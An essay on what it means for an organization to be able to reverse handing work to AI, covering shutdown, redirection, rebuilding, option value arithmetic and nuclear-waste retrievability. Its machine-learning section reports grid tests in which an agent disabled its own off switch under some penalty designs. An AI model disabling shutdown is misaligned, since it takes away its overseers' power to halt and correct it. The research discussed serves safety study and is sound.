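# When is handing a function to AI reversible? The power to stop it and the ability to run it

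## What reversing a handover to AI could mean

A decision is reversible, in the ordinary sense, if the people who made it can later undo it. Reversibility comes up whenever an organization hands work to an AI system, because the organization must decide before it knows how well the system will perform over the years. But "we can always reverse it" may describe several different abilities, and an organization can have some without the others.

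A hypothetical insurer employs 400 people in its claims office to decide about 2,000 claims a day. They read each file, check it against the policy, and pay or refuse the claim. The insurer replaces the office with AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out the same steps without a person approving each one, and the 400 people leave. A year later, complaints about refused water-damage claims have doubled, and the board wants to go back to having people decide claims.

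### Four abilities

The directors all want to reverse the handover, but they mean different things by it. One wants the agents shut off by tonight, before they refuse anyone else. Another wants to keep them running but change how they treat water damage. A third wants a different supplier's system, and a fourth wants to bring back a claims office staffed by people.

The function is the work to be done, here deciding and paying claims. The provider is whoever or whatever does that work at a given time, which was the 400 people last year and is the agents now. Each director asks for a different power over the function or its provider. The insurer and the figures in the right-hand column are invented.

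| Ability | Meaning | A test for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | People can halt the provider within a set time, without causing greater harm than the halt prevents | Within ten minutes of the order no agent decides or pays another claim, and the wait harms claimants less than further wrong refusals would |
| Redirection | People can change what the provider does while it keeps running | Within a day a new rule on water damage governs every decision, and the agents still decide 2,000 claims a day |
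| Rebuilding | People can put another acceptable provider in place, human or not, within a stated time and cost | Within four months, and for at most £6 million, a new provider decides 2,000 claims a day with no more errors than the old office made |
| Operational capability | People can perform the function themselves, at an acceptable level, with the AI off | From the fifth working day after a halt, staff decide at least 600 claims a day for as long as necessary |

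Given unlimited time and money, almost any insurer could hire and train a new claims office, so "we could do it by hand again" is informative only if it includes a deadline and a number of claims per day. The number of claims alone can determine whether the insurer has operational capability. At the old office's pace of five claims per person per day, 600 claims a day need 120 people and 2,000 need all 400. An insurer that has kept 150 trained people therefore has operational capability at 600 claims a day but not at 2,000.

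Shutdown needs the same treatment. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a catalogue for people who audit AI systems, Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) ask developers to write down how fast an emergency stop must take effect, what state the system should reach, how reliably it reaches that state, and how much damage is justifiable on the way. It also has to be clear what stops. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. The insurer might switch off every agent while its mailing system keeps sending the refusal letters the agents wrote that afternoon.

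An organization can have some of the four abilities without the others, and having the hardest doesn't guarantee having the rest. The insurer can halt its agents in minutes but cannot do their work. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki write that an organization may keep the legal authority and physical access to intervene, yet still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

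Suppose a second insurer, by contrast, keeps all 400 of its claims staff employed, well practised and ready to take over. Its agents pay claims by instant bank transfer. At two in the morning a faulty update makes them approve every claim, and at eight a supervisor notices and turns them off. The insurer can still handle claims as well as it ever could, but it lacked the power to halt the agents within the few minutes that mattered. A third insurer might be able to halt its agents but not redirect them, because it rents them from a supplier that allows customers to cancel but not to change how the model weighs evidence.

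Rebuilding can also happen where no human workforce ever did the job, as with the internet's domain names. Each newer ending, such as ".shop", has a registry, a company that keeps the master list of names with that ending and runs the servers that answer lookups from other computers. People maintain those servers but could not answer the lookups by hand. ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, therefore keeps substitute operators under contract in case a registry fails. ICANN's *Emergency Back-end Registry Operator* page names three, from Canada, China and the United Kingdom, and lists the five critical functions they take over, including answering lookups. They do not take over extras the failed company sold, such as web hosting. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* describes the takeover as temporary, preferably ending within 12 months.

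Murphy (2024), in *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*, reported that ICANN put five domain endings run by one company, Asia Green IT System, into the emergency programme within about a week, apparently after the company stopped paying the contractor that ran its systems. This was an easy test of the scheme, because four of the five were dormant and had no outside customers. Under the plan for going back, a new provider takes over a short list of functions under a contract signed in advance, and people never do the registry's work by hand.

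### The arrangement and its past effects

The board could also mean two things by "undo". It may want to change who or what decides claims from now on. Or it may want to reverse the handover's past effects: the payments the agents made, the claims they refused, and the dismissal of 400 people.

The insurer can reopen every refused water-damage claim while the agents keep handling new ones, or rehire the entire claims office without reopening any old claims. Halting the agents does not help a family that has already sold its flooded house at a loss. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that once people have acted on harmful outputs, stopping the source may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place.

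The dispute over reversing handovers to AI is about whether the arrangement can be changed back. If people also had to be able to erase a step's past effects, hardly anything an organization does would be reversible, including ordinary hiring and firing. Past effects still matter because some of them determine how hard the arrangement is to change. For example, the insurer cannot simply reopen the office after dismissing 400 people, because they have found other jobs and nobody has trained successors.

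### Safe states and tolerable outages

Whether halting a function does more harm than it prevents depends on what happens while nobody performs it. Railway signalling is designed to be what engineers call fail-safe, which means that when the system fails, the signals turn red and the trains stop. A stopped train can stand on the track for hours without hurting anyone. An aircraft can't safely stop in flight, so its flight-control computers have to be fail-operational, which means they keep working through a fault.

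Whether a function can stop depends on whether it has a safe state, a condition in which people can leave a halted system without harm building up. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that car engineers use terms such as "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" inconsistently, and proposed stricter definitions. They define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". After a fault, a fail-safe system gives up its function and moves to a well-defined safe condition, while a fail-operational system continues at full performance. A fail-degraded system continues safely at reduced performance. Their example is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish the trip slowly. Other writers call any system that maintains a minimum level of service fail-operational, and this looser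 sense is enough to separate functions that can stop from those that must keep going.

Stolte and colleagues make two observations that also apply to offices. The first, taken from Kopetz's work on real-time computing, is that a safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, not of the computer. An idle server therefore doesn't show that the claimants are safe. The second is that nobody can judge whether a state is safe without looking at the neighbouring systems. Their example is a steering system with two electric motors. If a fault makes the first motor go limp, that motor has failed safely, but the car's safety depends on the second motor, which may be strong enough to steer normally, strong enough to steer only with reduced force, or too weak to steer. Similarly, a car that pulls over after a fault depends on other drivers to go around it.

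Stopping an AI system safely often depends on a person who can take over. Poretschkin and colleagues point out that a robot vacuum cleaner reaches a safe state when someone switches it off, while a moving driverless vehicle may have to slow down gradually and send warning signals. They also mention handing control to the user as a way of making a failed system safe, which only works if the user can do the job. In such a design, shutdown capability depends on operational capability, so an organization that lets its operational capability decay may lose the ability to shut the system down safely, even if the off switch still works.

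Claims handling differs from both the signals and the aircraft because it has a safe state that lasts only for a limited time. If the agents stop on a Friday evening, very little happens before Monday. If they are still off three weeks later, some policyholders have run out of money for temporary housing. The limit is the tolerable outage, which is how long a function can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

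The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises Britain's banks and insurers, already requires insurers to set an impact tolerance, a limit on acceptable disruption, for every important service. A firm may find this limit by supposing that the service is down for a certain time, judging the consequences, and lengthening the time until the disruption would endanger the firm or, for an insurer, the protection of policyholders. The tolerance must include a length of time. It may also include a service level, such as a percentage of normal capacity below which the service will not run for longer than a set period. The tolerance must hold at peak times too, which for an insurer could include the week after a storm. The firm sets it on the assumption that a disruption will occur, regardless of its cause or likelihood.

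Some functions have far shorter limits. The emergency process can begin once a registry has failed to answer lookups for a total of four hours in a week, according to *Emergency Rescue*, a page by Nominet, the British company that is one of ICANN's three substitutes.

A firm that has set a tolerable outage for a service may still have good reason to suspend it. The Prudential Regulation Authority acknowledges that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, and gives the example of a firm that cannot be sure the data behind the service are reliable. An insurer whose AI agents may be refusing valid claims is in much the same position.

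Comparing the tolerable outage with the table shows which of the board's plans can work. If the insurer can tolerate five working days without any claims decisions but needs four months to install another provider, it cannot halt the agents first and rebuild afterwards. It must either keep the agents running until the replacement is ready, redirecting them as well as it can, or find people to handle the urgent claims in the meantime. The 600 claims a day in the table come from this second option. Even a five-day outage leaves a backlog of 10,000 claims, which a new provider working at exactly the old pace will never clear.

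### Two rival definitions

Which of the four abilities make a handover reversible depends partly on what people want to restore. In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, an article on environmental and other public decisions, Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". He treats it as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the far end. He argues that how far a substitute will do depends on whether people value the thing itself or its performance. In the insurer's case, people may want the claims office itself back or may only want claims decided properly.

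On one definition, a handover to AI is reversible only if people can run the function themselves. An off switch, a way to change the agents' rules and a second AI supplier may all be worth paying for, but none of them reverses the handover, because they leave the work either to an AI system or to nobody. The insurer's handover is reversible in this sense only if it can put 120 competent people to work on the files by the fifth day, however many other AI suppliers are available. Sienicki and Sienicki come close to this view. They warn that the ability to revise a delegation may decline as people lose the knowledge, resources and organization to work without it, and they ask whether delegation is reversible in practice, not whether people hold a nominal right to withdraw it. But they don't fully adopt the definition, since they count independent fallback systems as well as human expertise among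 the remedies.

On the rival definition, a handover is reversible if people can halt, redirect or rebuild the provider at acceptable cost, and the next provider may be another AI. Verbruggen's wording fits this definition more easily because it emphasises performance. "Acceptable cost" has to cover harm during the outage and any lasting loss of quality as well as money and time, so a working off switch is not enough if using it leaves claimants unpaid for four months. The insurer meets this definition if a second supplier can take over by the deadline and within the budget while the old agents are redirected to keep claims moving, even if nobody on its staff could decide a claim unaided. Suppose instead that an insurer kept all its people but would go bankrupt if it returned to manual work, and has no other way to halt, redirect or replace its agents at acceptable cost. Its handover is reversible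 on the first definition but irreversible on the second.

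## Option value and reversal cost, with a worked example

To judge whether its reversal cost, the total cost of going back, is acceptable, an organization needs some idea of what being able to go back is worth. Option value is the value today of being able to choose differently later, after learning more. Economists worked out the idea in the 1970s to help decide whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards.

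### What it is worth to wait

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefits, which is usually a reason to restrict it somewhat. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument as a two-period model, which is easy to follow with some invented numbers.

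A government is considering damming a valley. The dam would bring a benefit of 10 in the first decade. In the second decade it would bring a gain of 60 or a loss of 40, with equal probability, depending on how valuable the lost valley turns out to be. Once the dam is built, nobody can remove it. Building now has an expected value of 10 + 30 − 20 = 20.

If the government expects to learn nothing by waiting, it will build in the second decade for an average gain of 10, so it does better to build now. But suppose biologists will have found out by then what the valley is worth. A government that waits will then build only in the good case, so waiting is worth half of 60, or 30, and the government should wait. Learning has raised the value of waiting from 10 to 30. Arrow and Fisher call this difference of 20 quasi-option value. Here it equals the loss that the government avoids, 40, times the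 probability of that loss.

Building now can be the better choice even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the dam brought 30 in the first decade instead of 10, building now would be worth 40 and waiting would still be worth 30, although the quasi-option value would still be 20. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note largely to correct the economist Freeman, who had confused the value of learning with the net advantage of preservation. In their model, the net advantage of preservation can be negative, although the value of learning never is. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that irreversibility is not by itself a reason to refuse an action. It lowers the action's benefits, which people then weigh against the costs as usual.

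Henry reached a similar result independently in 1974. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) write that a rational person who expects more information before making later choices will take a more reversible position today. They tested this on subjects who chose a portfolio first and an investment afterwards, and the choices strongly supported Henry's result.

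According to OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without the opportunity to learn, the government in the example gains nothing by waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives the corresponding rule for a firm, which should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the value of the information it would gain by waiting.

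### Reversal at a price

Most business decisions are easier to reverse than building a dam. A firm can usually sell a machine it no longer wants, though for less than it paid. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) compares investment decisions to financial options, contracts that give their holder the right, but not the duty, to buy or sell something at a set price. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) applies the analogy to firms that can later expand or contract, within limits.

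Suppose a machine costs 100 and will earn 160 if demand is strong or 20 if it is weak, with equal chances. It earns 90 on average, so a firm that could not resell it would not buy it. If the firm can sell the machine for 60 as soon as it sees that demand is weak, the average rises to 110 and the firm would buy it. The right to reverse the purchase at a loss of 40 is therefore worth 20 to the firm.

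But if the firm can also wait until it knows the demand and still pay only 100, it will buy only in the strong case, for an average profit of 30, compared with 10 from buying now. Abel and colleagues find both effects in general. The option to disinvest raises the incentive to invest, and the option to expand later lowers it.

A handover to AI resembles the machine more than the dam. Rebuilding human operation is like reselling the machine at a loss, and handing over next year is like buying it later. An organization that can reverse a handover cheaply therefore has reason to hand over more, or sooner, than one that can't. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* argues that when reversal costs nothing, uncertainty no longer affects the timing of an investment, because the firm need only compare current revenue with the current cost of capital. Likewise, an organization that could switch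 between people and AI for free could use whichever did better that month.

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the Arrow–Fisher–Henry value is the value of learning, given that one preserves the thing, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving it when one can learn. In the valley where the dam brings 10 in the first decade, the Arrow–Fisher–Henry value is 20, which is what learning adds to waiting, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 10, which is how much waiting beats building by.

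### A worked example

In this example, an organization has handed a function to AI. The figures are invented and count the benefits and harms to everyone affected. Human operation would yield 100 over the coming year. AI operation would yield 150 if the system is sound, which has a probability of 0.9. There is a 0.1 probability that the system has drifted, meaning that its conduct has moved away from what the people responsible for it want, and AI operation would then yield −200. At the start of the year, people learn whether the system has drifted before they act.

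If the AI is sound, they leave it running. If it has drifted, the result depends on what they are able to do about it. Calling the value of their best response *x*, the expected value of the handover is

$$0.9 \times 150 + 0.1 \times x = 135 + 0.1x.$$

| What people can do if the AI has drifted | Value in that case | Expected value of the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −200 | 115 |
| Halt it, with no harm from the outage | 0 | 135 |
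| Halt it, with an outage that loses 300 | −200, because nobody would use the halt | 115 |
| Rebuild human operation at a cost of 60 | 40 | 139 |
| Hand the work to staff kept ready | 100 | 145, before the staff's upkeep |

The third row shows the difference between an off switch and shutdown capability. The switch works, but using it would increase the loss from 200 to 300, so the organization is exactly as badly off as one with no switch.

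Staff kept ready matter only in the bad case, and there they replace whatever people would otherwise have done. Their value is therefore

$$p \times (\text{value of human operation} - \text{value of the best alternative in the bad case}),$$

where *p* is the probability of drift. If the organization could otherwise rebuild for 60, ready staff are worth 0.1 × (100 − 40) = 6. If halting and rebuilding are both worse than leaving the drifted AI alone, they are worth 0.1 × (100 + 200) = 30. Suppose that keeping them trained and practised costs 10 a year. An organization that can rebuild for 60 should let them go, and one whose only alternative is to live with the drift should keep them.

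The 30 is also a quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. An organization that kept its staff but learned nothing would still choose the AI, for 115, because human operation yields only 100. Learning raises the 115 to 145. Fisher and Hanemann, agreeing with Freeman on this point, say that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured decision analysis, not an input to it. An organization that has already worked through the table would therefore count the same benefit twice if it added a further sum "for flexibility".

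The alternative in the rule can be another AI system. Suppose the organization could install a second supplier's system for 20, with the same one-in-ten chance of drift and no way back from it. The replacement would be worth 115 − 20 = 95, so ready staff would add only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. But the second system may share the first one's faults, perhaps because both suppliers built on the same language model. If drift in the first raises the chance of drift in the second to one half, the replacement is worth −25 − 20 = −45, and rebuilding human operation is again the better choice. The value of keeping human staff ready therefore depends heavily on how independent the organization's AI suppliers are of each other.

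#### Changing the probability of drift

The next table keeps everything else fixed and varies *p*.

| Probability of drift | No way back | Harmless halt | Rebuilding at 60 | Ready staff, before upkeep | What ready staff add to rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 146.5 | 148.5 | 148.9 | 149.5 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 115 | 135 | 139 | 145 | 6 |
| 30% | 45 | 105 | 117 | 135 | 18 |

If the chance of drift is 1%, the organization's way back hardly matters. At 30%, a handover with no way back is much worse than the 100 that people would have produced, but a handover with ready staff still beats that figure if their upkeep costs less than 35. With no way back, the handover beats human operation only if the chance of drift is below about 14%. Being able to halt the AI harmlessly raises that limit to 33%, and being able to rebuild human operation at a cost of 60 raises it to about 45%.

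The value that ready staff add over rebuilding alone changes thirtyfold between the first row and the last. That is a problem because the probability of drift is the figure an organization is least likely to know. It may have years of records on staff costs, but none on how often a new kind of system goes wrong after several years of use.

#### Changing the outage loss and the rebuilding time

If people can only halt the AI, each extra unit of outage loss lowers the expected value by a tenth of a unit, until the loss reaches 200. For example, the expected value is 125 when the outage loss is 100. At 200, halting is no better than letting the drift continue. Beyond that point people would not halt, so a larger outage loss would not change the expected value.

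The value of rebuilding depends on how long it takes, more than the single figure of 60 suggests. Suppose the 60 consists of 35 for hiring and training and 25 for the output lost during the three months this takes, a quarter of the year's 100. If rebuilding takes six months instead, the lost output is 50 and rebuilding is worth only 15 (100 − 35 − 50). If it takes about eight months or more, rebuilding is worth less than nothing, and the organization does better to leave the function stopped for the rest of the year.

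That assumes stopping the AI does no harm. If an outage would instead lose 25 a month (300 a year), people do better to keep the drifted AI running while they rebuild, because it loses only about 17 a month. Over a three-month rebuild, the drifted AI loses 50, and hiring and training cost 35. The new staff then produce 75 in the remaining nine months, so the net result for the year is −10.

| Months to rebuild | Best alternative if a halt is harmless | What ready staff add | Best alternative if a year's halt loses 300 | What ready staff add |
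|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 4.3 | 40 | 6 |
| 3 | 40 | 6 | −10 | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 8.5 | −85 | 18.5 |
| 9 | 0 (halt only) | 10 | −160 | 26 |
| 12 | 0 (halt only) | 10 | −200 (leave it running) | 30 |

If the function can stop safely, ready staff are worth at most 10, however slow rebuilding is. If it cannot, their value keeps rising as rebuilding slows, up to 30. So the case for keeping people in practice is strongest when a function cannot be down for long and its staff take a long time to train.

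However, the one-year horizon understates the value of rebuilding, because hiring and training are a one-time expense and a rebuilt office would keep producing in later years. Over five years, an organization might well accept a nine-month rebuild that the table shows as not worthwhile.

### Drift that nobody notices

The example assumes that people learn whether the AI has drifted before they act, and much of the result depends on this. If they instead discover drift with probability *d*, and otherwise leave the AI running all year, the expected value with ready staff is 115 + 30*d*. This is 145 if they always notice, as in the table, and 130 if they notice half the time. If they never notice, it is 115, the same as with no way back, and the organization gets no benefit from paying to keep staff ready.

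Reversal cost is a poor guide to option value here because it stays the same whether or not anybody is watching. An organization might be able to return to human operation in a day at almost no cost, but that option could still be worth nothing to it if nobody is watching. *Information and the concept of option value* shows more generally that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole but can't exceed it. That result applies to a choice between full development and none. The article adds that some of its conclusions need modification when people can choose any level in between.

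In practice, people more often get warnings, such as a run of complaints, than certainty about whether the AI has drifted. A low reversal cost helps here too, because it lets them act on weaker evidence. With staff standing by, a mistaken return to human operation loses only 50 (100 instead of 150), so switching is worthwhile once the chance of drift exceeds one in seven (about 14%). If going back means rebuilding at a cost of 60, a mistake loses 110, and switching is worthwhile only above 31%.

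Suppose a warning puts the chance of drift at 25%. Leaving the AI running is worth 62.5 on average and rebuilding is worth 40, so an organization without ready staff will keep the AI running despite the risk. An organization with ready staff will switch to them and get 100. The earlier figure of 6 omits this advantage because it was calculated as if people knew whether the AI had drifted, so it understates the value of ready staff when the evidence is ambiguous.

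### Acceptable to whom, and when

The example adds up everyone's gains and losses, but only some of them go to the organization that decides whether to return to human operation. For the hypothetical insurer whose agents refuse valid claims, suppose drift costs claimants 250 and saves the insurer 50, which gives the total of −200. Suppose also that human operation yields 80 for claimants and 20 for the insurer, for a total of 100. Going back would improve the total by 300 but leave the insurer worse off by 30. The insurer would therefore have a financial reason not to go back, even if it had trained staff ready to take over.

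A low reversal cost therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will reverse the handover. A definition of "acceptable cost" has to specify whose costs count, and someone other than the insurer may need the power to order the reversal.

Adding up the losses also assumes that they are comparable. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way, and that irreversibility remains poorly defined. He distinguishes two conceptions of it, one based on option value and the other on the loss of something qualitatively distinctive. The worked example deals only with option value. A family that lost its home because of a wrongly refused claim might not agree that a saving elsewhere makes up for it, and the arithmetic can't show that the family is mistaken.

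The cost of reversal can also depend on when it happens. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (1999) models firms whose costs of disinvesting vary with time or with the amount of capacity already installed. The cost of taking a function back can likewise grow as an organization comes to depend on the AI. Managers who understood the work retire, and other departments redesign their procedures around the AI's output. Retrieving nuclear waste similarly costs more as a repository fills and closes.

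Suppose rebuilding costs 60 in the first year and 20 more each year after that. By the third year it costs 100, and rebuilding is worth no more than a harmless halt. Over the same period, the value added by keeping staff ready rises from 6 to 10. If their upkeep is 8, an organization that looks only at the first year will dismiss them and regret it by the third. Paying the 8 again won't correct the mistake, because the organization would first have to rebuild the staff it dismissed. An organization that decides one year at a time can therefore gradually lose its ability to reverse the handover, even if each decision looks sensible by itself.

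The cost may jump further if many organizations go back at the same time. An insurer whose system drifts can hire experienced claims handlers from its competitors. If all the insurers rent the same system, they will all need those people in the same month, and a budget based on one firm's rehiring will be far too small.

An organization that wants to call a handover reversible "at acceptable cost" should estimate the cost of reversal for each year after the handover and say who would pay each part. A single estimate made on the first day, when the old staff still remember the work, will probably understate the cost of reversing later.

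### Learning by delegating

Handing over a function later keeps both possibilities open, but option value favours waiting only if we learn something by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent when the information arrives without development, as when biologists study a valley's plants while the valley is still intact. Learning is dependent when only development provides the information. Their example is oil off the California coast, where finding out whether a structure holds commercial quantities requires drilling exploratory wells. They accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for at least some development, though they think independent learning is more often relevant to environmental decisions.

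In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier makes the stronger assumption that only an irreversible commitment brings new information. The usual preference for the less irreversible choice can then disappear.

Handing work to AI involves both kinds of learning. An organization can test a system on old files, or watch how other organizations fare with it, without handing over any work. But it may have to give the system live work to learn how it behaves over a year, with real claimants responding to its decisions.

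It matters a great deal how much of the work the organization must hand over to learn whether the AI is sound. Fisher and Hanemann note that in Freeman's model any development, however little, gives the decision-maker all the information, and that other assumptions lead to different policies. We can show this by extending the worked example to two years. Suppose a one-year trial on 5% of the work would reveal whether the AI is sound, and suppose yields are proportional to the share of work. The trial year produces an expected 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 115 = 100.75. In the second year the organization uses the AI if it is sound and its existing staff if it is not, which produces an expected 145, for a two-year total of 245.75.

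A full handover at the start yields an expected 115 in the first year, because people don't yet know whether the AI has drifted. If the handover can't be reversed, the second year also yields 115, and the total of 230 is worse than the trial's. If rebuilding is possible at a cost of 60, the second year yields 139, and the total of 254 is better than the trial's. The trial is better only if the best response to drift is worth less than about −42. On these figures, a trial is a substitute for a good way to reverse the handover, and an organization that can already reverse it well loses money by starting with a trial.

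The calculation favors the trial by assuming that 5% of the work reveals everything. Some kinds of drift may appear only after the AI handles most cases and few people remain to compare its decisions with their own. But the calculation also understates the trial's value by holding the cost of rebuilding at 60, because a full handover increases that cost.

### Two measures from machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried to give AI agents themselves a measure of which options their actions remove. Their work concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible under a reward function, a formula its designers supply. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot whose designers made a mistake in the reward function. If the robot breaks expensive equipment before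 they notice, correcting the function doesn't restore the equipment. Two proposals deduct a penalty from the agent's reward for such actions, and each resembles one of the rival definitions of a reversible handover.

#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin by asking whether the agent could still get from one state of the world to another. They score the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise a value in between that falls with the number of steps needed. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state 10 steps away scores about 0.90 and one 100 steps away about 0.37.

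A simple penalty would ask only whether the agent can return to a chosen baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the answer is no, so breaking a hundred vases costs the agent no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all possible states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\big).$$

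Here *s* is the current state, *s′* the baseline, and *R* the reachability score. In one of their tests, on a small grid, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box right or down prevents an exact return to the starting position, but pushing it down also traps it permanently in a corner, which makes many more states unreachable. The agent receives a higher penalty for pushing it down, so it learns to push it right, even though that route is slightly longer.

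The agent's behavior depends heavily on the choice of baseline. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the present with the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. When they instead compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt took it off, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to break. They avoided both results by comparing the effects of each action, including later ones, with the effects of doing nothing at that step.

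Relative reachability resembles the definition that requires people to be able to run the function themselves, since both depend on whether an earlier condition can still be reached. But relative reachability measures which states the agent can reach, so "people decide the claims again" would count as reachable if the agent could bring it about, even if no one else could. It also gives every state equal weight, and it counts the time a return takes but nothing else the return requires. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the last two limits and suggest ways to remove them.

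They also note that doing nothing may be disastrous. If an agent driving a car on a winding road stops steering, the car crashes, so a comparison with doing nothing would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Functions without a safe state raise the same problem, because almost any conduct looks harmless compared with an immediate halt.

#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various goals, whatever states it passes through on the way. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside the main one. For each of these, the agent estimates how much reward it could still collect after taking an action, and how much after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

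$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

*Q<sub>i</sub>* is the most reward the agent can expect under auxiliary goal *i*, *a* is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus this penalty, which is scaled and multiplied by a number that sets how cautious the agent is. A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), gives a method for adjusting that number while the agent runs.

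The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designers really want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in the box test five were enough to keep the agent from wedging the box in the corner. Their explanation is that the ability to reach one goal tends to go with the ability to reach many others. For example, a robot that breaks the factory's equipment becomes less able to make any kind of product.

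The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being shut off, disabling the off switch increases its ability to achieve almost everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply. In the test with an off switch, the agent disabled the switch under the version that penalized only losses, and also under relative reachability with its baseline of never having acted. Under the full version, which planned several steps ahead, it left the switch alone. A simpler version that didn't plan ahead failed, because a comparison over a single step misses most of the effect of a later shutdown. These tests used small grids with a handful of objects, so they show that the design choices matter but are little evidence of how the penalty would work in an insurer's claims system.

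Attainable utility preservation is closer to the definition on which people need only be able to halt, redirect or rebuild the provider at acceptable cost. It doesn't depend on how a goal gets achieved, just as that definition doesn't depend on whether the next provider is human, and its treatment of the off switch protects people's power to halt and correct the agent. But the formula measures the agent's own abilities. An agent could keep all of them while the people around it forgot how to do the work, and the formula would penalize it only if their forgetting affected what the agent itself could achieve.

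## Nuclear waste disposal: a reversal that costs more at each step

In the worked example, the cost of rebuilding rose by an invented 20 a year. In the deep burial of nuclear waste, the cost of reversal really does rise with each stage of the work. The engineers and officials who plan the burial have argued about this cost since the 1970s, so their definitions of reversibility are unusually careful.

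High-level waste is either spent reactor fuel or what remains after a reprocessing plant has extracted the reusable uranium and plutonium. It stays dangerous for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Most countries with nuclear power prefer to put it in a geological repository, a network of tunnels deep in stable rock, where containers, clay and the rock keep it away from people. The goal is passive safety, which means the site stays safe once people stop looking after it.

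At first, planners saw little need to be able to retrieve buried waste. A committee of the US National Research Council wrote in 1957 that the waste could go underground without concern for its recovery. Barthe (2016), in *Technical democracy and nuclear waste*, writes that French policy before 1990 likewise treated irreversible burial as the "best solution". A 1978 review for the US president acknowledged that too little was known about how a repository would perform, and recommended keeping the waste retrievable for an initial period. *Aspects of Governance in the Practical Implementation of the Concept of Reversibility* traces reversibility in French law to an Act of December 1991.

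A repository therefore has to become permanent eventually, but people want to be able to change their minds during the century or so it takes to fill and close it. So its planners have to state exactly what can still be changed, and until when.

### Changing a decision and retrieving waste

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) worked with 15 countries for four years to define reversibility and retrievability. Its *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Radioactive Waste* (2012) defines reversibility as the ability in principle to reverse decisions made while a disposal system is being put in place step by step. Retrievability is the ability in principle to recover waste after it has been placed in the repository. Engineers can change some decisions without retrieving any waste. For example, if they fill one section and then learn that another kind of container would last longer,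 they can use the new container in the next section and leave the old packages where they are.

This is close to the difference between changing the insurer's arrangement and undoing its past effects. But a repository's past effects are in known places underground, so its planners can also describe what it would take to undo them. The NEA does this with a six-stage scale. The last column below shows what each stage means for the people who would have to do the work.

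| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieving it involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage, before disposal | Moving the package |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Bringing the package back the way it came |
| 3 | In a sealed disposal cell | Removing the seal or filling first |
| 4 | In a sealed zone, with the access tunnels filled in | Clearing the tunnels, then opening the cell |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Digging a new way in from the surface |
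| 6 | In a closed repository in the distant future | Digging in, and perhaps recovering waste from containers that have decayed |

With each stage, retrieval becomes harder and more expensive, while safety depends less on people and more on the rock and the barriers. The scale gives no costs or dates, and its proportions vary with the repository's design, so it only ranks the stages. A repository can be at several stages at once, because operators may seal some sections while still filling others.

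Besides digging, retrieval requires a new licence and probably new buildings to receive the waste, and it exposes workers to radiation. According to the NEA, the normal operating budget would cover removing an occasional package for operational reasons, but a larger retrieval would get funding only when somebody decided to do it. A society could therefore inherit waste that it is technically able to retrieve without inheriting the money to do so.

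### What French law keeps open

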